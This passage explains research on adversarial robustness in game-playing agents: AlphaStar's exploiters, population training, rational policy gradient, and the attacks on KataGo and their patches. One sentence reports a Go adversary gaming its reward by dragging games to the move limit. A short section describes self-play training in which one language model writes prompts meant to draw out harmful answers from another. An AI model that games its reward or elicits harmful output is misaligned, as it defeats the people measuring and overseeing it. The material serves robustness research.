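In the full league, the main exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents grew more robust. The exploiters may also have had too little time between resets. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller project that rebuilt the league, found that exploiters with shorter training periods could hardly catch up with the main agent, and that the problem grew as training went on. With the original number of steps, each period would have taken the project more than ten days. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three roles add significantly to the computation.

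On the official game server, AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players. They won 25 of 30 games with one race and 18 of 30 with each of the others. Their opponents did not know who they were playing and could not study AlphaStar over repeated games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

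### Whether more opponents make an agent harder to exploit

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the missing test on a small scale by training new adversaries against finished agents. Their agent trains against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Each opponent gets as much training as the agent, so the total is $n+1$ times the agent's own training. Vinitsky and colleagues instead divided a fixed amount of experience among their disturbance adversaries.

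The first game was a zero-sum version of laser tag, with populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Czempin and Gleave trained each agent for 25 million steps, froze it, and then trained an adversary against it for up to 50 million steps. Adversaries outscored self-play agents on average after fewer than 15 million steps. Larger populations generally delayed this, and with 80 opponents the adversaries needed almost twice as many steps.

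The defence took a lot of computation for what it achieved. Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps in total, and an attacker still needed fewer than 30 million. The results were also noisy. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average, while those attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against the self-play agents was less stable, so the later decline may be weak evidence of how robust these agents were.

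Their second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. One player knows which is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. The standard attack failed until Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages from a list of 50 symbols. The messages had no effect on the game, so a perfect player would have ignored them, but they gave the adversary a way to confuse its victim.

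Training against two opponents was enough to prevent most of this. When attacked, agents trained this way earned about as much as self-play agents did against their usual opponent, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 brought no clear further gain. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on the size of its observations, and Simple Push has only a handful of strategies. If they are right, a game with as many strategies as StarCraft needs a large population. Each opponent in such a game also takes much longer to train.

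### Aiming for an equilibrium without a league

DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, avoids cycling without a collection of opponents. It plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces. It learns by self-play with altered rewards:

1. Choose a reference policy.
2. Train both players with a penalty for moving away from the reference, and credit each player with the opponent's penalty so that the game stays zero-sum.
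3. When training settles, make the result the new reference and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, the penalty grows as the agent moves from a mixed reference towards always playing paper. The agent therefore settles on a mixture instead of overshooting it, and each new reference brings the mixture closer to equal thirds. AlphaStar's main agents learn to counter the specific exploits they meet, while DeepNash is trained towards a policy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash reached the top three of an online Stratego ranking. However, the convergence proof does not cover its neural network, and Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute how exploitable DeepNash is.

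### Adversaries in cooperative tasks

An adversary lowers the agent's return in a zero-sum game by playing well, but in a team task it can do so by refusing to take part. Suppose two robots have to carry a table through one of two doors. They earn 1 if they choose the same door, 0 if they choose different doors and −1 if the second robot refuses to move. An adversary controlling the second robot will always refuse, so the first robot earns −1 whatever it does and can't learn from its reward which door to choose.

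Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and illustrate it with a similar game. They fix it by requiring the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one policy its partner could have. This rules out refusing to move but allows choosing the right-hand door, which is the best response to a partner that also goes right. The worst the adversary can do to a robot that always goes left is therefore to go right, which exposes the robot's over-reliance on one door. The robot's safest policy is to choose each door half the time, which earns 0.5 on average with any partner that meets this requirement.

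In a zero-sum game, this rule changes nothing, because the most harmful adversary is already the best response to the victim.

Checking the rule directly would be difficult, so rational policy gradient (RPG) builds it into the training. Every adversary gets a practice partner, the manipulator. The adversary, with weights $\theta$, only tries to earn as much as possible together with the manipulator, whose weights are $\phi$:

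$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta U(\theta,\phi)$$

Here $U$ is the adversary's own expected return and $\alpha$ is the step size. The manipulator then changes $\phi$ so that the updated adversary, $\theta'$, does as much harm as possible when it plays with the victim. In the example, the manipulator goes right, the adversary learns to go right with it, and the victim, which goes left, fails. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

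Lauffer and colleagues used RPG to train an adversary against an agent that plays the cooking game Overcooked. The agent scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 when paired with the adversary. It expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, and the adversary went anticlockwise, so they blocked each other. Without RPG's rationality constraint, the adversary would simply have sabotaged the cooking.

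They also trained agents against such partners in a game where two players earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing each other's position. Both attacks in the table use RPG, one to minimise the victim's reward and the other to maximise its regret, as PAIRED's adversary does.

| Training | Reward at the end of training | Lowest reward under the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
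| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The agent learned nothing from ordinary adversarial training, as expected from the example with the doors, and both RPG versions were much more robust than self-play. The first attack barely reduced the self-play agent's reward, to 0.96, while the second reduced it to 0.16. If both adversaries kept to the rule, the first should have done at least as much damage as the second, so its search probably missed the weakness.

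Lauffer and colleagues found the same problem in methods that train a varied set of partners by rewarding pairs of agents for failing together. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents from two such methods scored about 2 or less with each other because they stood in front of the plates to stop their partner from finishing a dish. The low scores made it look as if the agents had learned incompatible strategies. Agents trained with RPG scored 240 with each other, since this kitchen leaves little room for strategies that really differ.

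RPG prepares an agent for partners that act sensibly in unfamiliar ways, but it does not protect against a teammate whose objective is to make the team fail.

### Removing legal moves

All the opponents so far let the agent choose any legal move. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studies an adversary that removes some of these moves before the agent chooses, as a broken motor or a disabled software function might. The adversary learns which move to remove in each situation, while the agent continues to train by self-play. The table gives a DQN agent's average result per hand in four versions of a simplified poker game, where 0 means an even match.

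| Situations the agent can face | All moves available | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

Learned removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times as much in the largest. In a separate test on the smallest game, where both methods interfered in the same number of situations, learned removal still did more than twice as much damage. Kujur reports no such test for the larger games, so part of the wider gap there could come from a difference in how often the two methods interfered.

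A Q-learning agent lost 0.58 per hand when some of its moves were removed only after training, but 2.65 after it continued training with the removals. One likely reason is that the opponent also kept learning and found out how to exploit a player with missing moves. However, freezing the opponent in an even simpler poker game reduced the average loss only from 0.98 to 0.84. Removing random moves during training as a defence lowered the loss from 2.45 to 1.82, with wide margins of error, and another defence with random removals did not help.

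The adversary's choices in that simpler game show why the agents could not recover. When the agent held the highest card and the opponent bet, the adversary removed the option to call, so the agent had to fold a winning hand. When the agent held the lowest card, the adversary removed the option to fold. No policy can avoid losses forced in this way. Kujur does not give the best possible score under these removals, so we cannot tell from the results whether the agents learned poorly or the game became much harder. Robustness to such removals may have to come from the system's design, such as a second way to carry out each critical action.

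### Language models as attacker and defender

Since 2025, researchers have also applied self-play to the safety training of language models, where the attacker writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and the defender tries to respond safely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model alternate between the two roles in a zero-sum game, with rewards based on another model's judgments of the answers. It reports that this produced more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, and a more robust defender than training against fixed attacks. It also proves that a defender at equilibrium would answer every prompt safely by the judge's standard, but nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-Cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models whose goals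 are not exact opposites. Its judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, which may make the rewards harder to game.

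## How KataGo was beaten

KataGo learned by ordinary self-play, without agents like those in AlphaStar's league whose only purpose was to find weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues attacked it, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far stronger than any human player, so the attack tested whether a program that strong is also robust.

### Stones, groups and liberties

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board and two in a corner. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes its stones.

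To survive permanently, a group normally needs two eyes, which are separate empty spaces inside it. To capture the group, an opponent must fill both eyes as well as every outside liberty, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberties while the other eye stays open. A group is alive if it can always avoid capture and dead if its owner can't save it. Human players usually leave dead stones on the board and agree to remove them at the end.

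Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go, a player scores one point for each of their stones and for each empty point that connects only to their colour. White gets extra points for moving second. The players don't negotiate over which stones are dead. The version used against KataGo removes dead stones automatically, but only from areas that the area's owner could hold without ever replying to the opponent.

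### How KataGo learns and chooses moves

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each possible move a probability, and the value output estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo also searches a tree of possible continuations. On every pass through the tree, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c)+1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives this formula. $V(c)$ is the average value found so far after move $c$, $P(c)$ is its policy probability, $n(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves from that position.

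Suppose the search has made 100 passes. One move has a value of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits, so it scores 0.69. Another has a value of 0.5, a probability of 0.3 and 10 visits, so it scores 0.80 and gets the next visit. A move with a probability of 0.001 and no visits gets a bonus of only 0.011. The search can therefore take a long time to reach a good move if the network gives it a low probability.

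During self-play, the policy output is trained to predict how the search divides its visits among the moves, and the value output is trained to predict the winner. The improved network then improves the next searches. KataGo started from random play and overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. Training the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked took the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor.

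Wang and colleagues estimate that this version plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At 512 visits they put its Elo rating at 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player at the time. That gap implies that KataGo would win about 98 per cent of games between the two.

### Training an opponent for one victim

The attack changes KataGo's own training method so that it produces a specialist:

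1. Freeze KataGo as the victim and give the adversary a small network with random weights.
2. Let them play each other, but train the adversary only on the positions where it had to move.
3. In the adversary's search, use its own network to choose its moves and the victim's policy network to choose the replies.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, replace the victim with a stronger version.

The adversary trains only on its own moves, because training on the victim's moves as well would teach it to imitate KataGo. The adversary starts from random weights because the attacker can query the victim's network but cannot copy its weights. For each position, the adversary's network needs about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's does.

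The third step resembles the approximate best response method of Timbers and colleagues. Taking the victim's replies straight from the policy network underestimates a victim that also searches, so Wang and colleagues tried simulating the victim's whole search. But against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million extra visits for a single move, so they mostly used the policy network's replies.

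At first, the adversary would lose nearly every game against a strong victim. It can still learn from these losses because its network is also trained to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. The curriculum also helps by starting with older versions of KataGo and moving on when the adversary wins more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages against victims that search.

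### Passing too early

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took 20.4 GPU-days, about 0.13 per cent of KataGo's.

The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the territory KataGo controlled elsewhere. Human players would have treated these stones as dead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the stones still on the board. Under the scoring rules, a connected empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player, so a single stone can stop 100 empty points from counting. The adversary's corner contained no KataGo stones, so it counted in full.

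KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and it won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move before the end, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 per cent. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

Wang and colleagues dispute the suspicion that KataGo was only following the human custom of passing once a game is decided. They say they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. But the exploit works only when KataGo uses little or no search. Even when the adversary simulated the victim's search, its win rate fell from 88 per cent against 8 visits to 8 per cent against 16. At 32 visits, still well below superhuman strength, the exploit no longer worked.

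Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that lets it pass only when it has no legal moves outside its pass-alive territory, the area it could hold even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won 46 per cent of games against the unpatched one, both without search and with 2,048 visits.

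The rule also created a weakness. In a position called seki, opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave such a position alone, but a program that isn't allowed to pass eventually has to play there. Another adversary learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the patched program, though it lost to the unpatched one.

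### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the patched program, eventually raising the victim's search to 131,072 visits. The resulting cyclic adversary works as follows:

1. It builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones.
2. It slowly surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. It removes the ring's last ways of escape while KataGo plays elsewhere, then captures the whole ring.

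FAR AI's *Game analysis*, from the research organisation where several of the team worked, describes one such game against the patched program with 1,600 visits. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves a human might find after a few months of play, but it lost by 83.5 points.

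The table shows the cyclic adversary's results when it used 600 visits. The victims are versions of KataGo from before its developers began training it on ring positions.

| Victim | Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
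| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The test at ten million visits had only 50 games, so the attack's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. The attack still clearly works against far more search than KataGo would normally use, since ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on powerful consumer hardware.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, just under 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and less than 2 per cent as many games. Most of the adversary's compute went into running the victim's long searches. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute, won 94 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

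### Why more search helped only partly

Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. The positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits.

The final adversary had trained against much deeper search and set longer traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for the earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move at one billion.

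The likely cause is how the network evaluates rings. According to Wu, whose explanation Wang and colleagues report, the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and the network then counts the same liberties again. It might judge a ring with three liberties to be as safe as an ordinary group with six.

Tests that make small changes to a position support part of this explanation. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one stone, which broke a ring but didn't alter which groups could survive or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reports similar tests in which closing the ring caused the error and merely surrounding another group did not. He says his account of the mechanism is unproven.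 The mechanism also can't depend entirely on convolutions, the type of network layer KataGo uses, because a later Go program without them had the same weakness.

Wu had noticed the misjudgement in 2020 or 2021, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew an opponent could exploit it consistently. Rings are rare in normal games, but the adversary learned to produce them in nearly every game.

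### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without retraining, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. The adversary's search still modeled its opponent's replies on KataGo's, so it often predicted the wrong moves.

A human adapted the strategy much better. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS. He also captured a ring in the game he lost, but KataGo had enough points elsewhere to win.

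Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The adversary's low win rate against Leela Zero therefore seems to be more because it specialised in beating KataGo than because of any resistance in Leela Zero. Other players later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

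### Average strength and worst-case strength

The adversaries are poor Go players in general. Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 public games on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It had no accurate model of its human opponents, but Wang and colleagues doubt that one would have helped much.

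KataGo can beat professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this loop because they place every player on a single scale. They predict results well against opponents who play ordinary Go, but a highly rated player can still lose almost every game to a particular strategy. The win rates against the unpatched program imply an exploitability of at least 0.95 at 4,096 visits and at least 0.44 at ten million, by the same calculation as for the AlphaZero replica.

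Self-play did little to correct KataGo's error, because its opponent rarely made rings and misjudged them in the same way. Stronger versions were not always harder to exploit. The adversary that beat the latest network in every game without search did much worse against a very early one. The early network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some happened to save the ring, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that it detected the trap.

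The defeats also started an argument about the word "superhuman", as in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. One commenter objected that humans had won with a strategy found by a computer, using 7 to 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The difficulty of finding the strategy matters when judging how likely an unaided human was to discover the weakness, but it offers less protection once the strategy is public, because a strong amateur can learn it from game records.

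## The KataGo patches and how far they held

After Wang and colleagues disclosed the ring attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to train the program on the positions it misjudged. This method, positional adversarial training, changes only where some of the self-play games begin:

1. Choose a position in which one side has built a ring or is about to complete one.
2. Let KataGo play both sides from there with its usual search.
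3. Train the network on the moves and the result, as after any other game.

Ordinary games rarely contain large rings, so this gives the network experience it would otherwise hardly get. Wu writes in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that even professional games contain too few rings to train on, but that the adversary made examples much easier to generate. He had fixed an earlier weakness, in a complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, by adding positions in the same way.

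*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that from December 2022 KataGo started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. Online players then found other kinds of ring, and as the collection of starting positions grew, the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

### May 2023: the original attack stops working

The patch worked against the attack it was made for. According to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, the network released in May 2023 beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games, even without search.

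Wang and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack by continuing to train the original adversary against the patched network. The new version won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5 per cent) at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true rate at 100,000 visits could be from about 7 to 33 per cent. The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

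### December 2023: another ring and a gift

By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May network and was superhuman at only 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries against it. One continued from the version that had beaten the May network. The other started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered rings, which made it more likely to find a new attack.

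The first was called the continuous adversary because its target kept changing to the latest KataGo network. It won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. It nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, while the original adversary's shapes had varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect the patch left fewer kinds of ring that worked.

The second adversary found an attack that had nothing to do with rings. It makes KataGo give away two stones and so bring a dead group back to life:

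1. One KataGo stone sits inside a group of the adversary's that should die.
2. KataGo plays a second stone next to it, for no good reason.
3. The adversary captures both by placing a single stone.
4. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the position from before the gift. The superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position.
5. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary completes a second eye, which makes its group safe.

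The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would gain KataGo nothing under other rules either. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. Its gifts at moves 344 and 366 each revived a group, and the one at move 366 decided the game.

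The gift adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, after training with 6 per cent of KataGo's compute. Its win rate fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. The team thinks this is because KataGo has to search the area enough to favour the gift but not enough to find what follows, which is hard to achieve against a long search.

At one stage of training, the adversary also learned to exploit its reward by prolonging games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit. The score could then favour the adversary even if it would have lost the finished game. After Tseng and colleagues began to count these games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59 to 22 per cent. It fell to zero after they penalised reaching the limit more than any ordinary loss.

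The adversary never won against KataGo's unpatched 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too, so the weakness was probably not new, and the adversary had specialised in triggering it in one particular network.

### May 2024: both attacks blocked, and a larger ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo also learned to resist the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one.

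Tseng and colleagues then trained the big adversary, named after its larger, elongated rings. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and needed only 293 more GPU-days. The big adversary won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536, and its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35 per cent of games and the continuous adversary won 27 per cent, although the big adversary's last stage of training had used about a quarter as much compute. The December network was therefore weaker than the earlier test against the continuous adversary had suggested.

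Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the unpatched KataGo by hand, learned all three attacks from game records and tried them on the December network without computer help. He won with the gift attack at 1 visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with the continuous adversary's ring at 512 visits, and he did it with a move that removed one of the ring's liberties while threatening a different part of the board. With the big ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

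### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's patch always responded to attacks that someone had already found, and it used a tiny share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a larger and more systematic effort would do better. They started from the unpatched 2022 network and the original adversary and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its win rate stops improving, with 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest in self-play.
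2. Freeze KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits or reaches a compute limit.

Preliminary tests had suggested that about 10 per cent of the training data should come from games against the adversary. A self-play game produces twice as much data for choosing moves as a game against the adversary, because KataGo learns from both sides in self-play. About 18 per cent of the games must therefore be against the adversary to supply 10 per cent of the data.

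In each round, KataGo soon beat the latest adversary in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100 per cent, and it still lost many games when it searched very little. Unlike the players in matching pennies, it did not forget how to beat earlier opponents, because its training data included games from all previous rounds.

The final adversary still won 59 per cent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Its training, including all the earlier rounds and the original attack, took 26 per cent of the compute used to train the final KataGo. Every adversary in the series captured rings of stones, but the shape inside the ring varied, from a very large group in one round to a small diamond of four stones in the last. A human who can defend against one of these variants can defend against them all.

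Finding the attacks was the bottleneck, taking 5,114 GPU-days over nine rounds, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent on the defence. In three of the later rounds, the adversary never learned to beat KataGo at more than a few visits, so the next defence trained against a weak opponent. The final adversary also beat the KataGo versions from those rounds, so the earlier adversaries had probably failed because their training had stalled, not because KataGo had become robust.

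A real attacker would not have the intermediate versions of KataGo to train against, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against the final version. The first is the atari adversary, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. It leaves many of its own stones in atari while KataGo's ring grows. The ring includes bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. These are normally strong because the owner can still connect the pairs if the opponent plays in the gap. Finally, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo should capture one of the stones in atari, but it connects the joint instead, which uses up the ring's last liberties.

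This adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096. The other fresh adversary, which begins by passing several times, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. When this second adversary plays Black, KataGo could pass too and win immediately with White's extra points, but one of KataGo's default settings prevents this. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* says that changing the setting defeats this adversary, but that training without the setting would probably have produced a different attack.

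The nine rounds gave KataGo real protection against new attacks when it searched deeply, but hardly any when it searched less. The atari adversary won over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the unpatched network. The atari adversary made little progress at higher visits, but it might still do so with more training, since the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

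### A Go program without convolutions

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the ring attack use, or probably use, convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about one corner must pass through many layers to reach the opposite corner. Tseng and colleagues replaced these layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in a single layer. If convolutions caused the weakness, the new program should not have it.

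The transformer program trained only on its own games, so it could not have copied KataGo's mistakes. At 65,536 visits, its estimated rating was slightly higher than any human player's. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the flying dagger, the opening that KataGo had needed special training to learn.

The original adversary, which had not been trained against the program, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found this the easiest of his attacks on the defended programs.

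Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust.

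### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. The compute column compares the compute used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked. The adversary's total includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no ring training | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
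| | | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Continuous adversary's ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary's ring | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
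| | Atari ring | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| | Ring after passing | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The original attack's compute is listed as 10 per cent here but 14 per cent in Wang and colleagues' paper because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training used more compute. The last two figures exceed 100 per cent because the transformer program trained only briefly. Training the program took 563 GPU-days, and adapting the original adversary to it took 409.

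In the introduction to their paper, Tseng and colleagues report two higher win rates without visit counts: 92 per cent for an adapted attack against KataGo's official patch, and 90 per cent for another attack against the program trained over nine rounds. Both figures are also in the peer-reviewed version of 2025. Neither appears in the table, but both are compatible with it if KataGo used fewer than 4,096 visits.

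The 92 per cent win rate seems to be for the big-ring attack. The introduction says that adapting the attack with that win rate took 8 per cent of the compute used for the defence. The big adversary trained for 1,448 GPU-days beyond the original one, which is 7.9 per cent of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days KataGo trained for between the start of the patch and May 2024. The big-ring attack won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, so the 92 per cent was presumably measured with a shorter search.

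The 90 per cent win rate in the introduction belongs to the final adversary of the nine rounds, since both are given the same compute share, 26 per cent. That adversary had to win 90 per cent of its training games at 256 visits before moving on to 512, so the introduction's figure probably comes from a few hundred visits. KataGo is still superhuman at that setting, but the win rates at 4,096 and 65,536 visits better show how far the defences held against deep search.

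### What the patches achieved

All the official patches stopped the attacks they were made for, without weakening KataGo overall. The nine rounds did slightly weaken ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final program was rated 107 points below the unpatched network, which corresponds to winning about 35 per cent of games against it.

FAR AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, says that the new attacks took more training compute to find than the attack on the undefended KataGo. This is true of the totals for the ring attacks on the official patch, which rose from 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary to 3,671 for the big adversary. But an attacker who already had the adversary that beat the May 2023 network would have needed only 293 more GPU-days to train the one that beat the May 2024 network, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train that network.

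More search also helped the defended programs less than it should have. Tseng and colleagues compared the adversaries with a baseline opponent, a copy of the defended program with a fixed amount of search, which the program can beat by searching more. The defended programs needed more extra search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat these copies, even though the adversaries play ordinary Go badly.

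Tseng and colleagues also propose a standard that does not depend on compute. They call a program human-robust if an ordinary skilled player could never take over partway through a game and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard. An amateur could stop the main ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the gift.

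### Local counting and learning backwards

Wu attributes the ring error to the network counting liberties and eyes along a group, which makes it count the same ones repeatedly in a ring. He estimates that this shortcut works for more than 99.9 per cent of the data from natural games, so training does little to make the network learn a harder method.

He gives further evidence in RobertJasiek's thread about Pelrine's wins. Years earlier, he had trained networks with too few layers for information to cross the board. When a large group had two eyes at one end, these networks predicted that the nearby stones would survive but made uncertain predictions about distant stones in the same group. This supports the idea that information travels step by step.

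The transformer result rules out the narrow version of this explanation, in which convolutions force the network to make the error, but a transformer could still learn the same shortcut. Although it can compare distant parts of the board directly, it may not learn to do so if simple counting almost always gives the right answer.

A lack of layers is also an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. After they changed one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7 per cent. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

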